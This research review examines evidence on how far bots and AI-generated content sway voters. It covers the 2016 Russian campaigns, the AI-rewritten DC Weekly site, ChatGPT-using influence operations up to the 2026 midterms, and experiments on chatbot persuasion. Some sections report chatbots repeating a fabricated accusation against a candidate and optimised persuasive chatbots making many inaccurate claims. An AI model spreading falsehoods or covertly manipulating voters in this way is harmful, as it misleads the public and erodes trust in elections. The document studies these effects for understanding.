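The third step is the weak one, because it assumes that adding pro-Leave tweets to a region would raise its Leave vote by as much as the comparison between regions suggests. Regions with more Leave voters will have more people tweeting for Leave, even if no tweet changes a vote. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, Gorodnichenko and colleagues write that bots could have affected the outcome if they influenced what people tweeted and if those tweets affected political choices, but the researchers had evidence only for the first condition.

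Bots mostly prompted tweets from people who already supported the same side, which makes it less likely that they changed votes. If a committed Leave voter tweets three times instead of once, Leave's share of tweets rises, but the campaign gains no votes.

Even the apparent reaction to bots may partly be a reaction to outside events. If a politician makes a striking remark in a televised debate, bots and people may both tweet about it within the same ten minutes, and the model would count the people's tweets as a response to the bots.

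### What the published version kept

The paper was published in a journal three years later as *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021). Its abstract replaces the working paper's claim that bots "could contribute to the vote outcomes" with the claim that they could increase political polarisation. The conclusion no longer mentions an effect on the vote results, and the calculation is now in the appendices, with somewhat different numbers.

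| | Brexit, 2018 version | Brexit, 2021 version | US election, 2018 version | US election, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tweets for Leave or Trump | 62.76% | 62.76% | 48.42% | 48.09% |
| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 60.69% | 53.89% | 54.13% |
| Vote points per point of tweet share | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Implied effect of bots on the Leave or Trump vote | +1.76 points | +1.12 points | −3.23 points | −3.62 points |

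Gorodnichenko and colleagues state in their appendices that the correlation between tweets and votes is not causal and does not measure persuasion. They still use it for what they call prediction, and repeat that the difference could have been large enough to influence the referendum.

The published Brexit correlation is too uncertain to show whether the tweets were associated with a gain or a loss for Leave. The chart covers 12 regions and gives a slope of 0.51 (the calculation uses 0.54) with a standard error of 0.50, up from 0.04 in the working paper. A 95% interval around the new slope runs from about −0.5 to 1.5. Multiplying it by the 2.07-point difference in tweets gives a range from a 1-point loss for Leave to a 3-point gain. The American slope is more precise, at 0.60 with a standard error of 0.19, but it is also a correlation and doesn't show that the tweets changed votes.

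The published version strengthens the evidence that people reacted to bots. When Gorodnichenko and colleagues controlled for the number of news stories in each ten-minute interval, the estimated reactions barely changed. They also found that people tweeted much less about Brexit while England and Wales were playing football on 11 June 2016, but bots carried on as before. This suggests that the bots were not simply following people, though both may have been responding to political events.

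Among accounts with at least 20 original tweets, about 10% in the Brexit data and 6% in the American data posted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other side, and then posted for the bot's side. Interpreting these figures would require a comparison group, because some people may switch just as often after retweeting a human. Hashtags are also an unreliable guide to opinion, since people use the other side's slogans to mock that side.

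The two main studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Eady and colleagues compared people's votes with what had appeared in their feeds. Gorodnichenko and colleagues had no data on how any individual voted, and they found that bots can probably make a side's existing supporters post more for a few hours.

### Why timing does not settle the cause

Ruck and colleagues checked whether Russian activity rose before the polls moved in 2016, in a study summarised in beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*. They compared poll results over time with the number of retweets and likes that Russian tweets received. For one candidate, changes in the polls consistently followed changes in retweets, with the best fit at a gap of one week. The polls did not predict later retweets.

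That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that good polls for a candidate led people to retweet the Russian accounts, but a third factor could still have affected both. Retweets respond to news within an hour or two, while polls respond more slowly because interviews take days and published averages include older surveys. An event that affected both would therefore show up first in the retweets, even if the tweets changed nobody's mind.

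There were many such events. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) gives the example of Clinton's stumble as she left a September 11 memorial ceremony, after which she paused her campaign because of pneumonia. Russian accounts reacted to the news, and voters could have reacted to it without seeing any Russian tweets.

Data on individuals have the same problem. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) found changes in how often users tweeted and in the tone of their tweets in the year after a Russian account first contacted them. The paper did not claim that the contact caused these changes. Someone who becomes more interested in politics will tweet more about it and is also more likely to come across political trolls.

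Almond and colleagues used Russian public holidays as a source of variation in Russian activity that was unrelated to American news. English-language tweets from the Russian accounts fell by 35% on those days. Between November 2014 and November 2016, prices on the betting market PredictIt implied that the Republicans' chance of winning the presidency was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays, and the Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. Only American citizens could bet on PredictIt, so Russians taking the day off would not explain the difference.

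This design is better than comparing the timing of two trends, but the analysis of betting odds covers only 15 holidays, so a few coincidences could produce the result. Russia Day in 2016, for example, fell on 12 June, the day a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Almond and colleagues found no holiday effect on the general mood of English-language tweets, on stock markets or on early betting for the 2020 election.

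Betting odds also exaggerate small changes in opinion. Suppose bettors considered the race even, and their uncertainty about the Republican's final vote share had a standard deviation of 3 points. A 0.9-point fall in the chance of winning would then correspond to a fall of less than 0.1 points in the expected vote share. The holiday effect, if real, is small enough to be consistent with the null result from the Twitter survey.

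### Effects that reached everyone

Comparing people who saw many Russian posts with people who saw few cannot detect an effect that was the same in both groups, however large it was.

Newspapers and television reported for weeks on the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democratic officials, so a voter with no Russian posts in their feed could have heard as much about the emails as anyone else. Eady and colleagues state that their results do not cover hacking or Russian activity on other platforms, such as Facebook. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years.

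Posts could also reach the public through people with large audiences. Almond and colleagues note that two of Trump's sons and his adviser Kellyanne Conway posted material from an account that was probably Russian. If a newspaper or politician repeated a Russian claim in their own words, the Twitter study would have counted it as ordinary domestic content. Someone who repeats a claim to friends may also change the views of people in the less exposed group, making the groups harder to compare. Christopher Bail told the news site PsyPost (2019) that his team had not examined whether trolls influenced the news cycle or public trust.

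The operation may have had its largest effect on public trust. Eady and colleagues suggest that it may have succeeded mainly by convincing Americans that it had worked. Researchers call this a second-order effect, meaning one caused by the domestic reaction to a campaign. Americans who believed that Russia had decided the 2016 election had reason to doubt the president's legitimacy. Eady and colleagues think this distrust may also have made people more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020.

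They did not measure whether news of the Russian operation lowered confidence in elections. This would be hard to measure because many Clinton voters had other reasons to distrust the result, and Trump told his supporters that elections were rigged. The effect is still plausible, because most Twitter users had about ten Russian posts in their feeds over eight months, while news about the operation continued for years. An AI-written campaign could lower confidence in the same way if people heard about it and believed it had worked, even if hardly anyone had read what it published.

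## AI-written influence campaigns from 2023 to the 2026 US midterms

On 20 September 2023, DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation, stopped copying other outlets' articles word for word and began rewriting them with a language model. The sudden switch let researchers compare its articles with and without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that after the switch the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of topics, and its articles were about as persuasive as before.

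The researchers measured what the site produced, but not how many people read it or whether American opinion changed. Investigations of later cases, up to the US midterm elections of November 2026, have the same gap. Investigators have counted articles, accounts and sometimes views, but none of their published reports compares the opinions of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not.

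### DC Weekly before and after its switch to AI

The operation used DC Weekly for what researchers call narrative laundering. It placed invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, on a site that looked independent, so that others would repeat them as news. One story claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

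The operation planted more than a dozen such stories. Most of the other articles probably served as cover, because a site with only a dozen stories would not look like a newspaper. Until September 2023, the operators filled the site with articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, replacing the original outlet's name with the site's own. After that, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

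The operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, which reveal the instructions it was given. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. Other notes contained scores for a story's importance, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose what to publish.

Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site and analysed the 22,889 articles it had published between April and November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the site switched to AI, so using those months as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase. They instead used the busier months before that, which gave the figure of 2.4.

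A before-and-after comparison correctly measures AI's effect only if nothing else changed at the same time. Wack and colleagues partly addressed this with a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits separate trends to the weekly counts before and after the switch and tests whether the count jumps at that point. It did jump, so gradual growth cannot explain the increase. But the operators could have hired more people that month, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. The Hamas-led attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch, also gave every news site more to publish. Data from a similar site that had not adopted AI would have helped separate these explanations.

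The evidence that DC Weekly's topics broadened is mixed. Wack and colleagues calculated the entropy of each article's topics, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this measures variety within articles rather than across the site. A site with 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The longer list of outlets that DC Weekly drew on is better evidence of breadth. The site also wrote more about guns and crime, even after an adjustment for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

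Wack and colleagues tested the articles' persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and asked readers how far they agreed with an article's main claim. Readers of either set agreed substantially more than people who had not read the articles. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 1.2 points out of 100 between the two sets, and the published statistics imply that a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely.

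So AI let the operators publish more articles without a visible loss of quality. If the audience stayed the same size, publishing 2.4 times as many articles would have meant less attention for each one on average. Only a handful of carefully crafted stories demonstrably spread, and the thousands of routine rewrites contributed mainly by making the operators' site look real.

After the BBC identified DC Weekly as Russian in December 2023, its operators quickly set up several similar sites that posed as newspapers from other American cities.

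### What people expected of the 2024 elections

In an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults, 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025, *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*). People who got their AI news from television were more likely to be concerned, while people who had used AI tools were about as concerned as those who had not.

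Officials and experts were worried too. Tech Policy Press recounts that Věra Jourová, then a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences. In the published debate *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would definitely affect the election, but that nobody knew by how much.

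AI researchers shared the concern. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey in which 79% of them were significantly or extremely concerned about AI being used to manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion, and 86% about the spread of false information.

These statements are hard to check against what happened. Jourová's comparison implies a large effect. Farid's forecast would be correct if AI had changed even one vote. The researchers reported how worried they were without specifying a date or size of effect, so an uneventful election year does not contradict them.

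Simon and Altay gathered counts of AI content from several elections:

| Election or source | What investigators counted | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Fact-checked content | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, several countries | Fact-checked misinformation | Less than 1% |
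| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| United Kingdom | Confirmed viral cases | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Confirmed viral cases | 11 cases |

Some incidents attracted wide attention. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, which a pro-Russian candidate won, a fake recording spread that suggested a pro-European candidate was rigging the vote. Simon and Altay consider the recording's effect unclear because distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already common there.

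The counts are more informative about deepfakes than about text, because fact-checkers can often recognise a fake recording, but a chatbot's false post looks like a person's. In the data described earlier, detectors flagged 2.39% of X posts about the American election as AI-generated by the end of 2024, which is also low but higher than most of these counts suggest.

### Simon and Altay's case that the fears were overstated

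Simon and Altay argue that a false message can change a vote only if someone sees it, and attention is scarce. Cheaper production does little to get messages seen, especially as the internet already holds far more false content than people read. They argue that demand is the limiting factor, because people who read misinformation mostly seek it out, and what they find usually fits what they already think.

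The reader must then believe the message. Simon and Altay point out that most people rely on a few familiar sources for political news, and AI cannot easily make them trust an unknown one. Better-quality content may not matter much either, because a real photograph with a false caption has long been enough to convince someone who wants to believe the claim.

A message that people see and believe may still not change their votes. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

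They also argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale in 2024, the effect would have shown up even in imperfect data, for example as discrepancies in the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones, and they call for much better data.

The strongest counterargument is that nobody knew how much AI content voters had seen. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote for Brookings that they built their own archive of AI-generated political content because systematic data did not exist. They were also responding to exaggerated stories about deepfakes, so their complaint about missing data applies to both alarming and reassuring claims.

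Surveys cannot fill this gap. Motyl and Gurley's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. Humans presumably made some of that content, and the same voters may have read AI-written posts without noticing.

A lack of visible effects is better evidence against large shifts in opinion than against small ones. If AI-generated text had moved support for a candidate by 1 percentage point, two polls of 1,000 people would have shown a significant difference about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if support had not changed. Finding no difference should therefore lower a 50% estimate of the probability that the shift happened to only about 49%. If the shift had been 10 points, the same polls would have missed it less than 1% of the time.

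This supports the position of Simon and Altay on large effects and that of their critics on small ones. Even a visible shift in opinion would have been hard to attribute to AI, because people are adding it to processes that were already complex (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

As with the Russian posts of 2016, the known shares of AI content in 2024 were too low to show what a much larger share would do. Simon and Altay's arguments about attention and trust are more useful than the fact that 2024 was uneventful, because they give reasons to expect that even if AI content were a large share of what is produced, it would not be an equally large share of what people see.

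### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that used its models in May 2024. None of the operations relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He told reporters that operators without a credible way to put content in front of people were "going to struggle" (Michigan Public, 2024).

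In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One campaign tried to amplify Americans' existing worries about data centres and energy prices. The accompanying *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI considered it important because of its target, and did not suggest that it had changed public opinion.

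In August, OpenAI banned Russian users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote the social media posts that advertised the site but, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, not the site's content. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign distributed material through Telegram and X, some of it in support of the German party AfD.

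Two larger operations followed in October. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and they were the first campaigns it had reported that it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Both had found ways around the distribution problem, and both used AI for only part of the work.

The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America, mainly intended to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false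 claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operation's widest-reaching success did not depend on a large volume of text. According to internal reports they wrote with ChatGPT, the operators impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that one such event took place. A Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Nobody has published a count of how many people heard the story. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are an unreliable measure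 of their influence.

The second operation was Iranian and focused on the war between the United States and Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, or six or seven a month. DC Weekly had averaged about 94 a day. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though only some of them will have seen any given article. The operators also produced social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

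The Iranian operation used AI to write both comments and articles. Hardly anyone saw the comments, though they were easy to mass-produce. The few articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI found the same pattern across the campaigns it examined, with stories in established media apparently reaching more people than fake social media accounts did. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. His account suggests that AI helped the operators more by improving their writing than by increasing its volume.

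In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The company did not measure whether either campaign changed anyone's opinion.

These reports probably give an incomplete picture. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so it has no record of operators who run downloadable models on their own computers. Careless operators are also easier to catch. The Russians drew attention to themselves partly by having ChatGPT write reports to their superiors.

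### A false video and the chatbots that repeated it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X. In it, a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and accused him of sexual misconduct. The next day, the fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), quoted the real person whose name the video used, who said he was not the man in it. The research company Graphika and other investigators attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

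The day after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether Talarico faced any accusation of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overview that appears above Google's search results all presented the invented story as an answer. The pages that the AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

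She attributes the error to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. For some hours, there was almost nothing online about the accusation except the accusation itself, so a chatbot searching for an answer found mainly the false claim. This would explain why chatbots did much better with older falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed familiar conspiracy theories, such as rigged voting machines, which journalists and courts had been refuting for years. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

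The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if every view had come from a different one, the video would have reached less than 5% of them. If it had lowered Talarico's support among those people by 5 percentage points, his support among all registered voters would have fallen by about 0.2 points. The audience could have been larger, since people may have shared copies or heard about the accusation elsewhere, but many viewers on X would have lived outside Texas.

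No one knows how many people received a false answer from a chatbot. Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem authoritative by giving it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, but the one about audience is harder to accept, because a chatbot gives such an answer mainly to people who ask about the candidate, and anyone who asked about sexual abuse had probably heard the accusation already. The answer could still have mattered to those people, since it seemed to confirm a rumour they were trying to check.

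The chatbots' replies also show how AI-generated text can spread a falsehood without an operator having to write or distribute it. Brandt considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots, but domestic groups are trying to. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. It also describes similar research on the right.

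The potential audience for AI-generated election text is large. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, also reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters had got election information from an AI search summary, and one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. These are the best available figures for voters' exposure to AI-generated text about the midterms, but they are self-reported and do not show whether the summaries favoured anyone.

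### Advertising and text messages in the midterms

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements in the midterm campaign. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with $50,000 on such advertisements in the 2024 elections. The project considered the 2026 figure almost certainly too low, because AI use is hard to detect. These figures don't measure how many voters watched the advertisements or what difference the AI made, since advertisements made with actors and a film crew might have been equally effective.

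Foreign and domestic material also overlapped. In the weeks before the vote, deepfakes of celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats, and Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees had blamed Russia. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that a conservative American nonprofit had run AI-generated attack advertisements against Talarico since at least June. Polls alone could not have separated the Russian video's effect on his support from the effect of these advertisements.

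Officials may also have been less likely to notice foreign campaigns in 2026 than in 2024. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. A lack of reported operations in 2026 would therefore be less reassuring than in 2024.

Text messaging is the use of AI that comes closest to delivering one-sided text to a large part of an electorate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that gave language models approved material and had them hold text conversations with voters. One candidate who did this was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The programs can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns mostly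 use them to ask voters what they care about, but some also try to change voters' minds.

Conversations with individual voters could matter more than a large number of social media posts, as a hypothetical example shows. If a campaign held 3,000 conversations a day for 30 days, each with a different voter in a district of 300,000 voters, it would reach 90,000 people, or 30% of them. If the conversations raised the candidate's support by an average of 2 percentage points among the people reached, support in the whole district would rise by 0.6 points. An opponent with the same software could cancel much of that gain, and many voters would ignore the messages or stop replying.

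CBS News does not report how many voters took part in such conversations or whether the conversations changed their votes. Campaigns could measure both more easily than anyone studying a covert operation, because they know whom they texted and could compare those voters with a random tenth they chose not to text.

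## How far one AI-written message or conversation moves a reader

In survey experiments, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot typically moves people's opinions on a policy by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By contrast, leaflets, phone calls and home visits from real election campaigns hardly change anyone's vote on average, according to years of experiments on randomly chosen voters. Much of this difference comes from the setting and the topic rather than from AI, because short policy videos shown in surveys move opinions about as much as chatbots do.

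### What human campaigns achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. They combined the 40 field experiments that Simon and Altay cite with nine new ones, in which a canvassing organisation visited voters at home in 2015 and 2016. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but it was based on fewer experiments.

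Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label. Campaigns also changed minds when they contacted voters many months before a general election, but those effects faded before election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember and fall back on party loyalty. If so, AI-generated text could change opinions about an unfamiliar policy more than opinions about a presidential candidate.

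An average effect of zero could also arise if opposing campaigns cancelled each other out. Kalla and Broockman rule out the simplest version of this, in which an opponent replied only to the voters the experimenters had contacted, because the opponent could not have known who those voters were. Still, everyone in these experiments had been hearing from both sides for months, which may be why one more message added so little.

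Advertisements have a small effect when researchers show them to people and ask for their views straight afterwards. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found this in 59 experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience. (The later *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight numbers but no conclusions.) Velez and colleagues consider the effect on how favourably people saw a candidate comparable to that of their eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which was about 1 point out of 100. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements in a real election, showing them more than 1.1 million times, and again found a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

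### A single article or message

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of AI propaganda using GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border.

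| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The same, using only the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best article on each topic using the same survey answers that they then averaged, which favored articles that had done well by luck. The other rows suggest that even GPT-3 could roughly match human propagandists if someone discarded its failures or improved its instructions.

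An increase of 19 percentage points is larger than a single message usually produces on familiar political questions. Most respondents had probably never thought about whether Saudi Arabia would pay for the wall, and they answered just after reading an article that said it would.

A single message has a smaller effect on policy opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved British adults by 6.1 points out of 100, and one from the larger GPT-4.5 by 6.9. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages changed American attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

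These single-message figures are the closest match for the AI-generated articles and posts that people come across online. The larger effects of conversation apply only when people talk to a chatbot or to an account that a chatbot runs.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Hackenburg and colleagues' study mainly examined what makes conversations persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 people rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, which took nine minutes. Averaged over all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

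Conversation was more persuasive than a static message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these as relative advantages of 41% and 52%, although their published point figures imply about 48% for GPT-4o. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's British study was much larger, so it could detect a difference that a smaller study would miss.

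Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, which shapes how a model responds, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and made a small model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. An influence operation could therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own computers.

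Tailoring arguments to the individual helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's own explanations of their views and, in some versions, details such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it either. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars agree that such microtargeting is persuasive, although some dispute it.

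Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

The researchers then estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation. They used one part of the data to choose the combination and another to measure its effect, which avoids the problem with Goldstein and colleagues' best articles. The estimate was 15.9 points among all participants and 26.1 among those who had initially disagreed.

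The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. In the optimised conditions, they made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, chatbots averaged 5.6 checkable claims, and 16% were inaccurate. So a person would have heard about seven inaccurate claims in an optimised conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

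False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Science News that lies were not more compelling than the truth (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many facts.

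### Chatbots against human persuaders

A campaign that replaces human writers with AI gains only the difference in how persuasive they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured that difference in text conversations about ten British policies. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and newer AI models by about 13. These effects may be larger than usual, because the debaters had voted for the policies they expected to argue most persuasively.

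The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to similar limits, it lost about 4 points and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. AI's advantage over skilled people may therefore be small on social media, where most posts are short. An AI would still be much cheaper than a champion debater and more persuasive than the average person.

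In another experiment, which measured behavior rather than survey answers, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Campaign videos are a harder test for AI persuasion, because campaigns can show the same good video to millions of people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with campaign videos in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude moved opinions on benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.35. In the second, which covered three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds moved opinions slightly more than conversations with a newer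 version of Claude.

Chen and colleagues may have underestimated what a chatbot can do. Their instructions to it came largely from training material for human canvassers and emphasised listening, compassion and rapport. In the British experiments, instructions based on a similar canvassing method did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But even if better instructions had doubled the chatbot's effect, the video would still have had half that effect in a third of the time some of these conversations take.

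### Voters' choice of candidate

Chatbots can shift voters' preferences in a national election, even though voters already know a great deal about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to chatbots that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, pro-Harris chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point preference scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

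The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland partly because people there had less settled views of their candidates than Americans had of Trump. That would fit the pattern in the campaign experiments.

Such shifts need not change anyone's vote, but Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to a pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, and 2.2 points less likely to choose Trump, than those who had talked to a pro-Trump one. For the leading candidates in Canada and Poland, the differences ranged from about 6 to 10 points.

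These differences compare people who heard opposite arguments, so they are larger than the effect of hearing one side compared with hearing neither. For example, the share choosing Harris rose by only 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation. In Canada, the share choosing Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a pro-Carney conversation, while the difference between the two groups was 8.4 points.

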